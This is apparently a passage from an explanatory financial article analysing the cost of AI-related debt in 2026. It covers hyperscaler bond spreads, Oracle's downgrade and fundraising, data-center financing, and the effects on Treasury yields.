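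A high concession can also be predictable. If every AI borrower paid exactly 18 basis points, the bonds would be easy to price even though they were expensive to issue. The actual variation was modest. Someone who expected November's concession to match the 2025–2026 average of 8 basis points would have been about 10 basis points too low, or $25 million a year on $25 billion of bonds.

The big misses came over months. In April, Meta's bankers could hardly have predicted a rise of nearly 90 basis points by November, and the buyers of Alphabet's euro bonds in May evidently didn't expect them to widen by up to 60. Reschke was right about the uncertainty, but most of it is about how prices will move between sales. On the morning of a deal, anyone who knows the old bonds' prices and a recent concession can usually predict the pricing to within 10 or 15 basis points.

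Investors did learn something from each sale about the next. Meta's buyers could use Alphabet's euro deal from two days earlier as a benchmark, and Meta's spreads were a similar multiple of Alphabet's at every matched maturity. The price of Microsoft's bonds barely moved on their first day of trading. We would expect both results if a sale reveals a price that other investors accept.

But investors learned mostly about the company that was borrowing. Microsoft's 95 basis points was little help in predicting Meta's 220. What investors learned also went out of date. If the market were settling on a stable price, spreads should change less with each new sale. Alphabet's 40-year spread rose by 35 basis points between February and August, and Meta's long spread by nearly 90 between April and November. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but neither company's spread appears to be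 settling.

The price of AI debt kept moving in 2026, so the banks had no fixed price to find. One reason is that a large sale can itself widen the spread on the next one, as Amazon's did in July. Changes in ratings and spending plans also move the price.

### Which deals failed to sell?

A canceled or reduced hyperscaler sale would have been the strongest evidence against Reschke's view. None of the hyperscalers' autumn deals was canceled or reduced, and Meta borrowed more than it had planned. Weaker borrowers were the ones that had trouble. At the time of Microsoft's deal, Jack Janasiewicz of Natixis Investment Managers told Bloomberg that the market was still open, but not for everyone.

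The strain was clearest in high-yield data-center bonds. Developers sold four such deals from July to early October, all below face value, according to Morgan Stanley data reported by 华尔街见闻. Only three of the previous ten were sold at a discount. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received $34.5 million less than it must repay. It also pays 7.875% interest and had to agree to repay part of the principal before the bonds mature.

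Having Meta as the future tenant didn't spare CleanSpark, probably because a tenant's strength matters less to lenders before the building exists. A $15 billion debt package for a Texas data center that Anthropic will lease has the same weakness, because Google's backing starts only when construction is finished. Until then the lenders carry the risk of delays and cost overruns, and 华尔街见闻's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋？* (2026) reports that the bonds will probably get a junk rating.

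In October, banks were also marketing $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) interpreted the debt's high interest rates and a provision on credit ratings as signs that lenders were nervous.

Even so, no major data-center deal had been forced out of the market by early October, according to The Information. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, said the deals had so far involved concessions. Developers cared more about opening data centers quickly than about the cost of borrowing.

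That may have changed after Thursday 5 November, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%. Democrats had just won control of both houses of Congress, and many winning candidates had promised to restrict data-center construction. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) says that "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, shelved bond sales, and that lenders tightened terms even on projects with a hyperscaler's guarantee. The article is an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, some AI borrowers either refused the price investors wanted or found no buyers.

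Reschke works on investment-grade debt, which excludes those companies, so his confidence could be justified for Microsoft even if it is wrong for a neocloud. But hyperscalers rent much of their computing capacity from weaker companies, so some of the data centers they rely on would still go without funding if only the strongest borrowers could sell bonds.

Meta's dollar bond sale closed on the day AI shares crashed, so buyers paid a price they had agreed on two days earlier. It is less clear how those bonds and Microsoft's traded over the following weeks. Goldman's Amanda Lynam expected spreads across the market to widen until early December, but only to slightly above their March high of 93 basis points, which would be a small move compared with the losses in shares.

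Alphabet was borrowing again within a week. Its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars drew early orders worth about US$5 billion on 12 November, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). That figure includes orders from the banks arranging the sales, so outside demand was smaller. On 20 November, the company raised another C$6 billion (US$4.19 billion), according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

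Alphabet could evidently still borrow during a selloff. But it is one of the strongest of the five companies, and it chose markets where a few billion dollars is a large deal. It did not ask US investors to take another $25 billion in either sale.

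## What would dearer debt do to the AI buildout?

By August 2026 the five hyperscalers had sold about $220 billion of bonds that year. A premium of 55 basis points on all of it costs

0.0055 × $220 billion = $1.21 billion a year

Alphabet alone planned at least $195 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 160 times as much. Even at 55 basis points, the highest published estimate, the premium gives a large company very little reason to cancel a data center.

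Higher yields don't raise the interest a company pays on its fixed-rate bonds until it has to replace them. Of the $25 billion that Alphabet borrowed in August, only $4.5 billion comes due before 2030. A company with more short-term debt has to refinance sooner. Replacing $10 billion of maturing 3% bonds with new ones at 8% would raise its annual interest bill on that debt from $300 million to $800 million without funding any new data centers.

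The premium is also only a small part of what a company pays to borrow. At a total yield of 6%, $220 billion of debt costs $13.2 billion a year in interest. The 85-basis-point rise in ten-year Treasury yields after the war with Iran began would add $1.87 billion a year to the cost of borrowing that amount, 50% more than the premium adds. A company deciding whether to build has no reason to treat a rise in Treasury yields differently from a rise in the premium.

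### The rate at which a data center stops paying

Take an invented data center that costs $10 billion, all of it borrowed. After electricity, staff and other running costs, it earns $1.5 billion a year for ten years, and then the building and chips are worthless. The owner repays the loan in ten equal yearly installments, interest included. The project breaks even at the interest rate *r* that makes ten years of income worth exactly what the data center cost:

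1.5 × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻¹⁰) ÷ *r* = 10

The answer is about 8.1%. The table shows what is left each year at four borrowing rates, first with the planned income and then with 10% less.

| Borrowing rate | Yearly installment | Left from $1.5 billion | Left from $1.35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.45% (Alphabet's ten-year coupon in August) | $1.32 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.03 billion |
| 6.00% (the same plus 55 basis points) | $1.36 billion | $0.14 billion | −$0.01 billion |
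| 8.00% (Oracle's 2037 coupon in November) | $1.49 billion | $0.01 billion | −$0.14 billion |
| 8.65% (Oracle's 2046 coupon in November) | $1.53 billion | −$0.03 billion | −$0.18 billion |

If income matches the plan, the premium cuts the surplus by about a fifth. If income is 10% lower, the break-even rate drops to about 5.9%, and the premium turns a small gain into a small loss. So a premium of 55 basis points can make a project unprofitable, but only if the project was already marginal.

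The 10% shortfall in income matters far more than the premium because it lowers the break-even rate by 2.3 percentage points, four times as much. The life of the equipment matters even more. If the same data center earned its $1.5 billion a year for eight years instead of ten, it would break even at about 4.2%, below every fixed coupon in Alphabet's August sale.

Real companies pay for part of a project with their own cash and deduct interest from their taxable income. They also want a profit, so they would stop building well before the rate reached break-even.

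### Do AI companies care what they pay?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks higher yields hardly deter companies from borrowing for AI. Ma quotes him calling much of the new corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because the companies expect such high returns from AI that they "don't really care what they're paying".

That attitude would make sense for a company that expected to earn 30%, but it would be reckless for one whose data center breaks even at 8.1%. At a 30% return, the hypothetical data center would bring in about $3.2 billion a year, and another percentage point of interest would cost $64 million, or 2% of that income.

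Companies do care about the price of an individual bond. Alphabet's banks cut the spread on its 40-year bond from 155 basis points to 130 in August, which saves the company $6.25 million a year. Bessent's remark is more plausible as a claim about how much companies build, since they may negotiate over 25 basis points and still build the same data centers at any likely borrowing cost.

It would be good evidence against him if a company cut or postponed its plans because financing had become too expensive, while its customers still wanted the capacity. It would also be good evidence if the companies whose yields rose most cut back most, despite similar demand. Neither had clearly happened by November. Alphabet raised its spending plan in July while its spreads were widening, and Meta borrowed for 30 years at a spread of 220 basis points.

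This only weakly supports Bessent, though, because expected demand for computing had also risen, and companies that have already ordered their chips can't stop quickly. Oracle comes closest to a counterexample because it promised to limit its fundraising after its borrowing costs soared, but it still planned to increase capital spending sharply this fiscal year.

If Bessent is right, spreads should widen further than they otherwise would. Normally some borrowers drop out as yields rise, which leaves fewer bonds for investors to absorb. In the earlier example, half of the demand for a $25 billion sale disappears, and a company indifferent to the higher spread still borrows the full amount at 240 basis points, up from 140. A company that cut the sale by $50 million for each extra basis point would borrow $21.4 billion at a spread of about 211.

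### Why weaker borrowers reach the limit first

Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, according to an analysis carried by Euronext. The ratios for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were below 1. If every company's average interest rate eventually rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would equal about 4.3% of those earnings at Oracle and less than 1% at the others. Oracle also needs outside money to keep building, so higher interest leads it to borrow more, which makes lenders more nervous.

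A weak company also has fewer alternatives if it loses a big customer. When S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB- on 9 July, it named OpenAI as a "key credit risk". The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue. If OpenAI collapsed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare computing capacity for their own services, but Oracle would struggle to fill its data centers.

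S&P also worried that Oracle would spend heavily years before much of the matching revenue arrived. It had raised its forecast for Oracle's 2027 capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion. According to PPC Land, S&P expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 to nearly 60% by fiscal 2028. Oracle was turning from a software company with dependable customers into a builder of data centers. S&P still gave the new rating a stable outlook, so it wasn't signaling another cut soon.

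Another rating cut would make Oracle's bonds junk and force investors who need an investment-grade rating to sell them (董, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*). Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the main US investment-grade index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). If holders of a fifth of those bonds had to sell, about $23 billion would reach the market at once. That is close to the size of a large hyperscaler bond sale, but without banks collecting orders from buyers beforehand.

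### Oracle's year of fundraising

Oracle (2026) said in a plan dated 1 February that it would raise $45–50 billion in calendar year 2026, about half of it from shares and securities that convert into shares. The rest would come from a single bond sale, and Oracle did not expect to sell more bonds that year. The $25 billion sale that followed drew one of the year's largest order books, perhaps helped by that assurance.

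Oracle then spent far more cash than its business produced. In the fiscal year that ended on 31 May, its capital spending rose 162% to $55.7 billion and its free cash flow was −$23.7 billion, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Stanciuc reports an S&P estimate that the deficit could widen to $42 billion.

By August, Oracle's spreads were close to junk levels, but JPMorgan's strategists still rated its bonds "overweight", advising investors to hold a larger share of them than the index does. 金融界 quotes the strategist Erica Spear as saying that JPMorgan was willing to be patient. The strategists thought Oracle's bonds offered good value compared with those of the other hyperscalers.

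An investor could share S&P's worries and still follow that advice if the yield were high enough. If an Oracle bond with a duration of 7 yields 150 basis points more than a safer company's bond, it will return more over a year unless its spread widens by about 21 basis points more than the other bond's. The extra yield is decent protection against ordinary bad news, but not against a cut to junk.

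Evidence for both views appeared in September. Oracle (2026) reported that quarterly cloud infrastructure revenue had more than doubled in a year to $7.4 billion, and that contracted future revenue had reached $664 billion. Eight days later, Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P had been too generous. The contracts are the best reason to lend to Oracle, but their value depends on how much the customers can pay.

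At an investor day on 28 October, Oracle tried to show that its need for outside money would end. It expected capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028. It targeted at least $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when analysts had expected free cash flow to still be negative (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, half in shares and half in debt. Its shares closed up nearly 11%.

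Five days later, Oracle raised the whole $20 billion. Oracle (2026) announced on 2 November that it had priced 86,206,897 new shares alongside the bonds. At $116 each, the shares cost buyers 11.2% less than Friday's closing price of $130.67, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). The five bonds add up to $10 billion:

| Maturity | Amount | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
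| 2029 | $2 billion | 7.000% |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% |
| 2037 | $2.5 billion | 8.000% |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.650% |

Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on these bonds. Its 2031 coupon is 1.6 percentage points higher than Meta's from a day later and 2.25 points higher than Microsoft's from the previous week. The bitcoin miner CleanSpark had borrowed in the junk market at 7.875%. Oracle evidently could no longer borrow at the rates its investment-grade rating would suggest.

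The sale contradicted Oracle's February plan, in which the company expected to sell no more bonds in 2026 and to raise at most $50 billion. Its two bond sales, its November share sale and an earlier $20 billion program of gradual share sales total $65 billion. On 28 October, however, Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, had described the last $20 billion as money the company still needed for fiscal 2027 and the final amount for this round of investment, so raising it quickly was consistent with the newer plan.

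Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 3.5% before the market opened on the day of the sale. *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) reports that they rose 6% the next day. Some investors were probably relieved that a sale they had dreaded was over.

Oracle has left itself little room for error. If S&P's figure of a $42 billion deficit is for fiscal 2027, the two $20 billion fundraisings almost cover it, but Oracle expects to keep burning cash into the next fiscal year. To reduce its borrowing, Oracle is counting on credit from suppliers, advance payments from customers, and customers who bring their own hardware. The two customer arrangements require a company such as OpenAI to find the money itself.

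Expensive debt hasn't yet stopped Oracle from building. Its capital spending for fiscal 2027 is expected to reach $90–95 billion, well above the year before. But Oracle can now promise less spending after that. If the new data centers bring in less than planned, it will have to break its promise on fundraising or build fewer of them.

### What could replace the bonds?

Selling shares brings in money that a company never has to repay. In June, Alphabet increased its share sale to $84.75 billion after strong demand, according to Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* (2026). Borrowing that amount at 6% would cost about $5.1 billion a year in interest. Selling shares avoids that interest but gives the new shareholders a permanent claim on Alphabet's profits, including any from AI.

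If AI investments earn 30%, selling shares is an expensive way to fund them, because bondholders would have accepted 6%. Shares turn out to be cheap if AI disappoints, since shareholders absorb the loss. A company sure of earning 30% would mostly borrow, so Alphabet's decision to sell shares suggests that it either was less sure than Bessent thinks or wanted to protect its credit rating.

Selling shares is least useful as a way to raise money for the companies that most need it. Oracle's stock had fallen by about a third in 2026 before the investor day. It sold its new shares for a total of $1.26 billion less than they were worth at Friday's close, which is more than a year and a half of interest on the bonds it sold the same day. A bad week for AI shares can also make investors wary of AI bonds, so companies may find it hard to raise money from either at the same time.

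Companies can also borrow against the chips. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell or rent them. JPMorgan's strategists expect chip-backed lending to be the next stage of AI financing and think the market could eventually reach trillions of dollars, according to 金融界.

Chips lose value as better ones appear, so a careful lender wants its money back quickly. Repaying $10 billion at 8% takes $1.49 billion a year over ten years, but about $2.5 billion a year over five. The hypothetical data center's income would almost cover the ten-year payments but fall far short of the five-year ones. Chip-backed loans therefore suit projects that earn a lot early on and do little for one that needs a decade to recover its cost.

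Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually keep the loans instead of trading them. They can tailor a loan to one project, and the loan doesn't add to the supply of public bonds. But private lenders also limit how much they will lend. 董 reports that lenders cut a loan to the Japanese investor SoftBank, secured on its OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found OpenAI, a private company, hard to value. A higher interest rate evidently didn't remove that limit.

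Some private loans also depend on companies already heavily involved in AI. Ma reports that Nvidia is using its own balance sheet to support AI deals. That helps weak borrowers get loans, but if demand for computing drops, Nvidia could lose chip sales and also have to pay the lenders.

The hyperscalers can't simply go back to paying from their own cash while spending at this rate. On the day of Reschke's interview, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers, including SpaceX, in both 2026 and 2027. S&P also expected leases and guarantees to play a growing part in financing the buildout.

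The remaining option is to slow spending, which saves far more money than any likely change in spreads. Postponing a tenth of a $200 billion budget frees $20 billion, nearly as much as one of the year's biggest bond sales raised. A company can most easily delay projects it hasn't started. If it stops halfway, a data center that has already cost $5 billion runs up $400 million a year in interest at 8% and earns nothing. If debt becomes too expensive, the first sign will probably be fewer new projects, while construction already under way continues for a year or two.

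### Do AI bonds raise everyone else's interest rates?

Ed Yardeni thinks AI companies have made borrowing more expensive for the US government. He argues that investors who buy corporate bonds have less money for Treasuries, so Treasury yields must rise to attract enough buyers. The government then pays more interest, runs a larger deficit and has to borrow still more. Mortgage rates tend to follow long-term Treasury yields, so home buyers would pay more too.

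Michael Cembalest, JPMorgan's chairman of market and investment strategy, has tried to compare the size of AI debt with government borrowing. Tiarsmith (2026), in *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*, reports his estimate that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt so far in 2026. The estimate includes debt issued by vehicles that borrow to build data centers, when the companies are ultimately responsible for the leases.

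Cembalest then converted the long-term part into "ten-year equivalents", which weight each bond by its sensitivity to interest rates. If a ten-year bond has a duration of 8 and a 30-year bond has a duration of 14, $10 billion of the longer bond counts as $17.5 billion. The conversion makes sense because investors have limited appetite for interest-rate risk as well as limited cash. The converted total was $303 billion, or 68% of the government's new long-term borrowing, which implies government borrowing of about $446 billion.

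The 68% compares the size of AI borrowing with only the long-term part of government borrowing. It doesn't mean that AI companies took 68% of the money available to the Treasury. Ma puts the federal deficit at close to $2 trillion for the fiscal year, and $320 billion is about 16% of that. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Reuters that by the end of the year AI debt could equal half of all the interest-paying notes and bonds that the Treasury issues (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

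Tiarsmith treats a Goldman Sachs count of roughly $300 billion as independent support for Cembalest's figure. The count supports the claimed amount of AI debt, but it doesn't measure how much that debt raises Treasury yields.

If AI borrowing raised Treasury yields by just 10 basis points, the government would pay an extra $2 billion a year on $2 trillion of new debt, more than the $1.21 billion that the hyperscalers would pay for a 55-basis-point premium. The hyperscalers' own interest bills would also rise, even if their spreads over Treasuries stayed the same, so the premium would understate what their borrowing cost them.

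It is much harder to show that AI bonds caused the rise in yields. Large deficits, oil prices during the war with Iran and a strong economy that kept inflation up also pushed yields higher. Companies pay the money they raise from bonds to builders and chipmakers, and some of it ends up in savings that can buy Treasuries. The better version of Yardeni's argument is about long-term risk, because investors have to hold the 30- and 40-year bonds no matter who ends up with the cash.

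Manoukian's more optimistic explanation is that investors may expect AI to make the economy more productive. They would then demand higher Treasury yields because they would expect faster growth and better returns on other investments. On that view, AI would be raising Treasury yields even if the hyperscalers had paid for every data center in cash.

The timing of yield changes could help distinguish the two explanations. If bond supply is pushing up long-term yields, they should jump when a company announces a large bond sale. If investors expect more productivity, yields should rise on good news about AI even without a bond sale. Bank of America thought that Amazon's surprise sale in July had helped to raise the ten-year Treasury yield by 8 basis points, which supports the supply explanation. But a single day is weak evidence, and a bigger spending plan can signal both more bonds and higher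 hopes for AI. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that experts were still debating the effect in mid-November.

The pressure may last because few hyperscaler bonds mature soon. Banks borrow constantly, but investors can buy their new bonds with the money repaid on old ones. Hyperscalers are asking for mostly new money. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, calls 2027 the real stress test. In his scenario, hyperscalers and chipmakers issue about $340 billion of ordinary bonds that year, possibly with a lot of additional data-center and chip financing.

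### How trouble could spread

Oracle's dependence on OpenAI shows how trouble at one company could spread to the rest of the bond market. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose about half its contracted future revenue while still owing rent and interest on the data centers. Its rating would probably fall to junk, and some funds would have to sell its bonds. Insurers that took losses on them might then stop buying bonds from Meta or Amazon, even if those companies could still easily repay. According to 董, S&P also thinks OpenAI's failure would badly hurt the other cloud giants.

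Any lender would find it hard to judge the danger beforehand. An insurer might own Oracle's bonds, a bond from a vehicle that built one of Oracle's data centers, and a stake in a private credit fund that lends to the same project. All three could lose money if OpenAI stopped paying, even though they look like separate investments.
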